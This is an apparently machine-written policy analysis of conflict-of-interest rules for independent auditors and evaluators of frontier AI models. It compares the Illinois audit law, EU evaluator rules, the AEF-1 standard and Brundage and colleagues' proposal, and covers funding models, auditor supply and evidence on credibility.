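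The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says the law helps ensure that auditors are free from financial conflicts of interest, but the law's clause on financial interests is narrower. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", and the ban applies to the "third party" that the developer hires, which will usually be an organisation.

Suppose a lead auditor owns $200,000 of shares in the developer. On a narrow reading, the Act's ban covers only the firm's own financial interests, so her firm can take the job if it discloses her shares. This reading seems more natural because the Act separately requires the report to disclose the conflicts of "any personnel involved in the audit". That requirement would have less purpose if nobody with a financial interest could work on the audit. A court might read the ban more broadly.

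The Act doesn't mention relatives either. If the lead auditor's husband owned the shares, the report would at most list them as her conflict of interest.

The clause may be too strict about index funds. The Act has no de minimis threshold and no exemption for diversified funds, so an audit firm whose pension plan held an index fund that owned Google shares would arguably have a financial interest in Google. The SEC's rule for company auditors avoids this problem by treating direct and indirect holdings differently.

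The Act sets no cooling-off period, so someone could leave a developer on Friday and start auditing it on Monday, or do the reverse. It also has no list of services that auditors may not sell to the companies they audit. Suppose a firm earned $1 million from a developer for the audit and $5 million for consulting. Both the consulting contract and the audit fee are financial interests in the ordinary sense, but the Act expressly allows only the fee. A court would have to decide whether the consulting contract is also allowed.

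The rule on payment prevents a bonus for a favourable report, but a developer that dislikes its auditor's findings can hire a different firm the next year. The Act also doesn't limit how long a firm can audit the same developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how outside evaluators could work inside developers, argues that rotating evaluators can make them less likely to grow too close to a company. Rotation would help less in Illinois, because the developer would choose the replacement.

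Developers also have some control over how the auditor works. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make sense for a company with secrets to protect, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that too much control over an evaluator's access and notes could undermine the evaluator's independence or credibility.

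### Who would catch a conflict?

The Act requires the developer to hire an independent auditor. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act. If a developer fails to hire an auditor, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

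An auditor who hid her shares would face no penalty under the Act, though other laws might apply. Illinois also won't license auditors or inspect their work, and nobody has to check whether their declarations are complete. The sampled partners at PwC declared only about 30% of their violations, even after being warned about criminal charges.

The published list of names may be the most useful safeguard. Journalists and rival firms can often find out where a named auditor used to work, but they will find it much harder to learn whether she owns shares in a private company. Privately held developers must tell the state who owns 5% or more of them, but in a company worth $100 billion that covers only stakes of at least $5 billion.

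### A stricter proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a fuller set of rules six months before Pritzker signed the law. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

The group includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could gain if audits became common, though the paper notes that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

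Under the proposal, lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit and would have to disclose indirect interests, such as shares held through a fund. Everyone else on the audit could keep their shares but would have to disclose them. Brundage and colleagues chose this compromise because many frontier AI experts own shares in developers, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Former employees of private companies may also be unable to sell their shares quickly.

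A weakness of the compromise is that the lead auditor often depends on other people's judgment. A specialist with $2 million in shares could choose the tests, run them and decide whether the results were alarming, as long as someone else signed the report. The ban would be safer if it applied to anyone who makes important decisions about the tests or their interpretation.

The proposal also covers several kinds of conflict that the Illinois Act leaves out or doesn't clearly address:

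- People who move between developers and audit firms, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period.
- Audit firms would keep audits strictly separate from consulting and other services.
- Firms would avoid depending on one client for a material share of their revenue. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15%, but the paper suggests that AI may need a higher one because there are so few frontier developers.
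- Public registers would list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. The paper acknowledges that the lead auditor might then lead in name only while a subcontractor does the work. It suggests requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, as Illinois will, because signatures have improved results in financial auditing.

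Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit to oversee the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects company auditors in the United States. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. This would fill the biggest gap in the Illinois law, since someone other than the developer would examine auditors' work and could punish bad auditors.

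### Other ways to pay

An overseer would not change who hires the auditor. Brundage and colleagues think that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. They list several possible funding sources but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

One option is for insurers to pay for audits, since an insurer that covers a developer's losses has a reason to want an accurate estimate of how likely they are. But the insurer's own losses are capped at the policy limit. If it covers up to $500 million, it loses no more in a $10 billion disaster than in a $1 billion one. It would therefore have too little reason to pay for tests of the largest risks, which are the ones the Illinois law addresses.

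Customers who rely on the models, particularly banks, hospitals and others in high-stakes fields, could also pay for audits. They would want the audits to be honest, but many might contribute nothing because they would benefit from audits that others paid for.

A regulator could collect money from developers and pay auditors from a common pool, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. The Illinois Act already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering the law. Legislators could have added the cost of audits to that charge and let the state choose the auditors.

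The industry could also run a pool itself. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund that frontier companies would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. Even a small levy could raise a useful amount. At 0.1% of revenue, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay $500,000 a year, and one with $20 billion would pay $20 million.

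An auditor paid from an industry fund would not have to please a particular client but might still have to please the industry. The Frontier Model Forum is fairly cautious about outside assessments, saying they may be helpful "in appropriate contexts". Much would depend on whether developers could decide which auditors received money. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems. The Gujarat experiment supports separating them, since it combined a central pool with random assignment of auditors.

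### The evaluators' own standard

While governments consider such rules, some evaluators have agreed on a few of their own. METR, AVERI, the research institute RAND and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. The forum has published a voluntary standard called AEF-1.

AEF-1 has sections on access to models, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's control over methods, openness about methods and results, and sensitive information. According to Brundage and colleagues, it bars payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence on a developer.

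SecureBio, which tests whether models could help people misuse biology, helped write AEF-1 and has explained how it applies the standard. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without payment, and it discloses in its public reports which arrangement applied. Developers can read a report before publication to identify confidential business information, but they may not hide a poor result. If SecureBio removes anything, it says whether the omission affects the conclusions.

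The standard leaves many decisions to each evaluator. It relies mainly on disclosure for conflicts other than payment by results, so a tester who owned shares could keep them and still take part. A voluntary standard also can't give an evaluator much bargaining power. In 2026, METR, a founding member of the forum, had to accept OpenAI's right to approve its published summary on GPT-5.6 Sol.

SecureBio goes further than AEF-1 in ways that help outsiders check its work. It publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, and it keeps some test questions private. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the private ones, SecureBio has reason to suspect that the developer trained on the shared ones. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath raised the same suspicion.

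### European rules and a federal alternative

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but companies have a stronger reason to follow it, because those that sign and comply are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code expects signatories to get independent outside evaluations of their models if they can find qualified evaluators. By January 2026, many developers had signed, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not, according to Brundage and colleagues. The code also calls for developers to give outside evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Free access removes one cost that developers could use as leverage over evaluators.

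The AI Act itself is binding and lets the European Commission evaluate models with the help of independent experts. In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules for choosing them. Officials would consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, or has had a contract with it in the previous 12 months.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, argued in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) that these rules were too weak. Officials would only have to take the criteria "into account", and experts would not have to declare their interests. The draft also left out research funding, free computing power and seats on advisory boards. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for a drug company in the last three years,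 and the European Food Safety Authority makes its experts declare five years of interests. Both agencies publish their experts' declarations.

Uuk proposed barring evaluators from having current ties to any developer and from taking a job with one for 12 months afterwards. Evaluators would also have to publish three years of interests. Until 2 August 2028, however, people could become evaluators straight after leaving a developer, because so few others are qualified.

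After that date, someone who left OpenAI in January 2029 could not evaluate any developer's model until January 2030. For the next two years, officials would take her old job into account only if she were evaluating an OpenAI model.

The transition period may not work as well as Uuk hopes, because many people who leave a developer still own its shares. If shares count as a current tie, former employees who can't sell them would be excluded from evaluations even before August 2028. Otherwise, the first official evaluations could come from people who would lose money by finding problems.

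The table shows how the main schemes would treat two people who want to lead an evaluation of the same developer. One owns shares in the developer, and the other stopped working there six months ago.

| | Status | Owns shares | Left six months ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Law, with audits from 2028 | Allowed with disclosure, on a narrow reading | Allowed |
| EU rules for expert evaluators | Draft of March 2026 | Officials consider ownership links | Officials consider the link |
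| Uuk's version of the EU rules | Proposal | Probably not allowed | Allowed until August 2028, then not |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Allowed with disclosure | Allowed, with disclosure of any potential conflict |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Proposal | Not allowed | Not during a cooling-off period, but could do a narrow technical task |

Federal rules could eventually replace the Illinois audit. The Act lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state's emergency management agency has designated it as a substitute. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to those in Illinois or stricter, so a scheme based on companies testing themselves would not be enough. Congress could still remove the audit requirement by overriding state AI laws altogether.

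### Are there enough auditors?

The audit requirement was contentious among some industry groups, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. A practical objection is that there aren't enough qualified, independent auditors. A developer might have to choose between an inexperienced firm and one with close ties to the industry.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating frontier AI safety. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute was larger, but its staff work for the government and are not for hire. Brundage and colleagues concluded that evaluators could not meet the demand if every developer wanted the deepest kind of audit at once.

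The Illinois audits may not need many people, however. If ten developers qualify and each audit takes ten people three months, the work would occupy the equivalent of 25 people for a year. Checking whether a company followed its own plan also requires fewer AI specialists than testing a model for unknown dangers. Accounting and law firms could do much of this work and subcontract the technical parts, since the Act requires an audit firm only to have experience employing or contracting with safety experts. Many firms already audit companies' information security.

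Auditors could also use AI to do more of the work, and Brundage and colleagues expect the field to rely heavily on automation. This creates a problem because the best models come from the companies under audit. For example, a firm that used Claude to audit Anthropic would depend on Anthropic's product for its findings.

A legal requirement should attract more auditors, because firms have little reason to train people for work that developers can decline to buy. The first Illinois audits are not due until 2028, which gives firms some time to hire. But Brundage and colleagues warn that requiring more audits can encourage firms to churn out poor ones. The Illinois Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but in January no generally accepted criteria were detailed enough for frontier AI.

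The shortage of qualified evaluators is a better argument for temporary exceptions than for permanently weak rules. The EU code excuses a developer that can't find one, which gives developers little reason to help increase the supply. Uuk's exception for recent employees would end on a fixed date, and he combined it with proposals for training programmes, public funding for evaluators and a register of people who have worked with the EU's AI Office.

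## Whether the same rules would make AI evaluations more credible

Supporters of conflict-of-interest rules for AI evaluators expect outsiders to believe an evaluation more readily if the evaluator has nothing to gain from the result. The best test would be to show people the same evaluation of an AI model, vary who paid for it or whether the testers owned shares in the developer, and measure how much they believe it. No published experiment seems to have done this. The closest studies examine who did the checking, or whether anyone did, so the effect of financial interests has to be inferred from other fields.

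### What people make of a check on AI

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey in which 72% of Americans surveyed wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48% who wanted the government to do it and 37% who wanted each company to. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% supported mandatory independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment.

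Verasight asked people which they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, the US government or Anthropic. 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

Experiments suggest that people value outside checks. In a survey experiment with 3,002 people, firms gained approval for having their AI audited, but respondents valued internal audits less than external ones. The evidence for labels is weaker. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, concluded from a survey and interviews that labels can tell users whether an AI system is trustworthy. But Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally made no difference to trust in an AI system, although they did raise it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. If that is right, an unknown evaluator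 may persuade few people even if its conflict-of-interest rules are perfect.

*The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) measured people's behavior, which is more useful than their stated views. Its 181 participants rated job applicants, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their ratings. Someone who moved from 50 to 60 after seeing a recommendation of 80 had gone a third of the way, for a score of 0.33. The average score was 0.06 when participants knew only that the advice came from an AI system, and 0.33 when they also read that an experienced colleague had verified it.

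A colleague is not an independent auditor, and each group had fewer than 50 people. It is more worrying that no colleague had verified the recommendations, which the researchers had written in advance. Participants relied on them more when told that a colleague had verified them, even though they didn't learn how. People might likewise trust a bad test more if it is described as "independently evaluated."

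Research on election audits also suggests that how a check is done can matter more than its result. For *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues ran survey experiments with 2,000 Americans. An audit's procedure, including who carried it out, affected confidence much more than its findings, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors.

The best evidence on financial conflicts comes from economics, where Barrios and colleagues found that disclosed conflicts lowered trust in research. In their survey, when an author had taken $1 million in consulting fees from a trading company, economists who study industrial competition lowered their trust by 36%, but financial economists lowered theirs by only 15%. The financial economists may have understood the work better, or they may have been forgiving of a conflict that is common in their own field. AI researchers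 who think their colleagues' shares are harmless could also be excusing a conflict because it is familiar.

### Shares that are hard to sell and funds that are hard to avoid

A PwC partner who owned shares in a listed client could sell them in a day, but a former employee of a private AI developer may have to wait until the company next arranges a sale. Until then, the company can influence when she gets her money and whether she gets any. An evaluator in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer even if her report wouldn't affect the share price.

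If Anthropic or OpenAI listed its shares on a stock exchange, former employees could sell them much more easily, though companies commonly make insiders wait about six months afterwards. A listing would also give the shares a public price. A rule like the American $15,000 exemption, which covers only publicly traded shares, could then apply to them.

But a listing would spread the conflict to more people, because index funds would buy the shares. Many savers already have an indirect stake in AI through funds that own Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, or Microsoft, which has invested heavily in OpenAI. Suppose an evaluator has $300,000 in a retirement fund with 5% of its money in Alphabet. Her indirect stake is $15,000, and a 5% fall in Alphabet's share price would cost her $750. A report on one model is unlikely to move the share price of such a large company by close to 5%.

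Banning stakes of this kind would exclude almost everyone with a pension, for little benefit. American officials and company auditors can generally keep diversified funds, and the same exemption makes sense for AI evaluators. A fund that specialises in AI creates a larger conflict. If the same $300,000 were in a fund with 20% in one developer, a 5% fall in that developer's shares would cost the evaluator $3,000. Owning the developer's rivals as well might not protect her, because an alarming report could hurt the whole industry. She would therefore have a strong reason to want AI to look safe, even if she had little reason to care which company won.

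### How many clients make an evaluator independent?

Other industries often limit revenue from any one client to 10% or 15% of the total, and an AI evaluator would need a lot of clients to meet either limit. If all clients paid equal fees, a 15% limit would require at least seven, because six would each supply 16.7% of revenue. A 10% limit would require ten clients, or eleven if each client's share had to be strictly under 10%.

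Unequal fees make it harder to keep each developer's share of the evaluator's fees within 15%. If one developer pays twice as much as each of the others, its share is 2/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of clients, so the evaluator needs at least 13 clients.

Evaluators may have few potential clients. Brundage and colleagues call a system frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. About ten developers could meet that definition, but several are Chinese and may never hire a Western evaluator. An American evaluator might realistically hope for five to seven clients.

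Even seven developers would be enough to keep only one evaluator under the 15% ceiling. If each developer hires one auditor a year and three audit firms share the work, two firms have two clients each and the third has three. Each client then supplies between a third and a half of its auditor's revenue from developers. For all three firms to meet the ceiling on this income alone, every developer would have to hire all three. A strict ceiling could therefore give one audit firm a monopoly.

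Firms can also meet the ceiling by earning more from other customers. An evaluator with four developers paying $1 million each would need total revenue of at least $6.67 million to keep each within 15%, so at least $2.67 million would have to come from banks, governments or other customers. To get each developer below 10%, it would need more than $6 million from those other customers. Large accounting firms could do this easily, although the partner who runs the audit might still depend on one developer for most of her work.

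For now, publishing the share of an evaluator's revenue that each developer supplies, even if that share is 33%, would probably be more useful to readers than setting a ceiling that no evaluator can meet. Evaluators should list free computing and model access separately, because revenue figures don't include them.

### Friends, careers and convictions

An evaluator who owns no shares may still hope to work for the developer, have close friends there, or believe that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Philosophers argued over whether people should declare such interests after O'Connor and Callender (2026), in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, called on philosophy journals to require authors to disclose ties to the AI industry. O'Connor and Callender were worried about what they call the tobacco strategy, in which companies support whatever research suits them, even if each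 study is sound.

Their open letter asked authors to disclose close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies. Victor Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI, replied in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* that authors should disclose industry funding, but that including relationships was probably too broad.

Patrick Lin, who signed the letter, asked where the demands would stop. The journal *Science* already asks authors about political, religious and other beliefs that might interfere with an unbiased publication process, and by similar reasoning a journal could ask how they vote. O'Connor answered that industry influence is different because companies often get involved in research to protect a dangerous product, and so systematically push the findings in one direction. Lin replied that political parties and organised religions sometimes do that too.

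Kumar also thought that the focus on industry overlooked a stronger bias against AI among academics. He argued that philosophers find it easier to publish criticism of AI than praise, and that AI threatens academics' status and makes their teaching harder. He concluded that a few industry-funded enthusiasts would make the literature more balanced. Callender pointed out that biased work can have a large effect even when it is a small minority, as it did with tobacco and climate change.

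Much the same argument applies to AI evaluators. Someone who took the job because she fears a catastrophe may read an ambiguous result as alarming, and donors may give more to an organisation that keeps finding dangers. It is less clear that declaring such beliefs would help. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, political ties lowered trust by 17% on average and financial ties by 27%, but the effect of political ties varied greatly depending on whether reader and author supported the same party. Readers might likewise use a declaration about AI risk mainly to find evaluators who agree with them.

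Long declarations can also hide the important items. If an evaluator lists $400,000 of shares among 20 conferences, friendships and opinions, readers may miss the shares. J.P. Loo, another participant in the philosophers' discussion, suggested that researchers could keep a standing register of minor interests such as subsidised trips and refer readers to it. An evaluation report could then start with the financial interests and link to the rest.

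The three kinds of non-financial interest probably need different treatment. A job offer or serious talks about one should count as a financial interest, as they do for American officials. Evaluators should tell their employer about close relationships at the developer so that the employer can assign someone else, but the public rarely needs the details. People can't divest their convictions, and recusing everyone with strong views on AI risk would leave few people who know the subject. It would be better to include people who disagree about the risks and to set the threshold for a "dangerous" result before testing starts, which would constrain both optimists and pessimists.

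### A former employee with unsold shares

Suppose Nadia left a private AI developer eight months ago and still owns $400,000 of its shares. She now works for a non-profit evaluator with 20 staff, which wants her to lead a test of whether the developer's new model can carry out cyberattacks. If an honest report turned out to be unfavourable and cut the value of the shares by 5%, she would lose $20,000. The developer's next share sale is six months away.

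If she discloses the shares, she can start immediately, and the team keeps the person who best understands the developer's safeguards. Outsiders could confirm where she used to work but not how many shares she has, because private companies don't usually publish what each former employee owns. They also couldn't tell how much her $20,000 had affected the many small decisions behind the result.

If she recuses herself, a colleague leads the test and signs the report. An outsider could see that she wasn't listed among the people who worked on it, but not whether she had advised the team informally. The colleague may also miss something she would have spotted. The studies of FDA committees suggest that losing expertise is a serious drawback, so the evaluator might let her answer factual questions in writing and publish the questions and answers with the report.

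Selling would remove the $20,000 stake, but she can't sell before the test unless the developer allows an early sale. If she found a buyer, she could commit now to sell at today's price, as Ian Hogarth did. She might also face a large tax bill, about $80,000 if she had paid almost nothing for the shares and the tax rate were 20%. Only federal employees can get the American certificate that defers this tax.

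| | What a bad report would cost Nadia | What an outsider could verify | What an outsider would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | $20,000 | Her old job, and that she made a declaration | The size of her holding and its effect on her choices |
| Recusal | $20,000, but she has no formal say in the report | Who signed the report and who is listed as working on it | That she did not influence her colleagues |
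| Divestment | Nothing through her shares | A dated statement from an accountant that she owns none | That she has no plan to buy back, and no hope of returning to the developer |

The accountant's statement wouldn't need to reveal how much she had sold, so it would protect her privacy better than a detailed disclosure and give outsiders more to check. Until she can get one, it would probably be best for her to stay out of the decisions and answer questions in writing. If nobody else at the non-profit could run the test competently, it could let her lead, but it should then publish its reasons for the exception and have someone without shares review her choices.

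### Would better access matter more?

Even if an evaluator sells every investment that creates a conflict of interest, readers could still have good reason to doubt her report, because she may not have had enough access to the model or reliable ways to test it. On this view, conflict-of-interest rules address a minor problem and leave the main ones unsolved.

Conflict-of-interest rules would not remove some of the limits on AI evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes the science as "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. Testers can't be sure they have found everything a model can do, since users may later find better instructions or connect it to new tools. Thorough testing can also take several weeks, which developers may not allow before a launch. The institute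 is a government body that doesn't sell evaluations to developers, so these limits don't depend on who pays.

Evaluations also have problems that selling shares does not solve. Testers often have too little access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors need to do more than send a model questions and read its answers, and warns that companies can disclose selectively. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer could submit one version of a model for testing and sell another. They suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret, which is difficult when the model runs on the developer's computers, where the developer can record them.

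In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The proposal places the best current practice at the first level and considers the top two not yet feasible.

A calculation shows when this objection holds. Suppose one in ten new models has a dangerous capability. A tester with today's access finds it half the time, and one with much better access finds it 80% of the time. A biased tester explains away some of the dangers she finds. Assuming no false alarms, the table gives the chance that a model is dangerous even though the tester reports that it is not.

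| | Tester finds 50% of dangers | Tester finds 80% of dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Reports everything she finds | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| Reports 90% of what she finds | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| Reports half of what she finds | 7.7% | 6.3% |

The sceptics are right if the bias is mild, since removing it lowers the risk from 5.8% to 5.3%, while better access lowers it to 3.0%. With severe bias they are wrong, because a tester who has better access but hides half of what she finds leaves a risk of 6.3%, higher than an honest tester with today's access. Nobody knows which row best describes AI evaluators. Studies of voting at the FDA suggest a mild bias, but Gujarat's factory auditors failed to report most breaches of the soot and dust limit.

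The two reforms also work better together, because a tester has to find a danger before she can be tempted to hide it. In the table, removing mild bias cuts the remaining risk by about 9% with today's access and by 28% with better access.

Immature methods may also increase the bias, because they allow more than one defensible answer, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator with a financial interest might not notice why she preferred one.

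Better access could even make readers rely more on the evaluator's independence, because they can't check confidential evidence themselves. In the economics survey, Barrios and colleagues found that using a company's private data lowered trust by 20% whatever the study's result, while using public data raised it by 4%. Giving an evaluator more access to a developer's confidential information might therefore make its report more accurate but leave fewer people believing it.

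Rules on shares also cost less than new testing methods, and evaluators can adopt them without the developers' permission. But a reassuring declaration could distract readers from a weak test, as the colleague's supposed approval did in the hiring experiment. Evaluators could reduce that risk by stating, next to the testers' financial interests, which version of the model they tested, what the developer wouldn't let them see and which changes to it would make the findings outdated.
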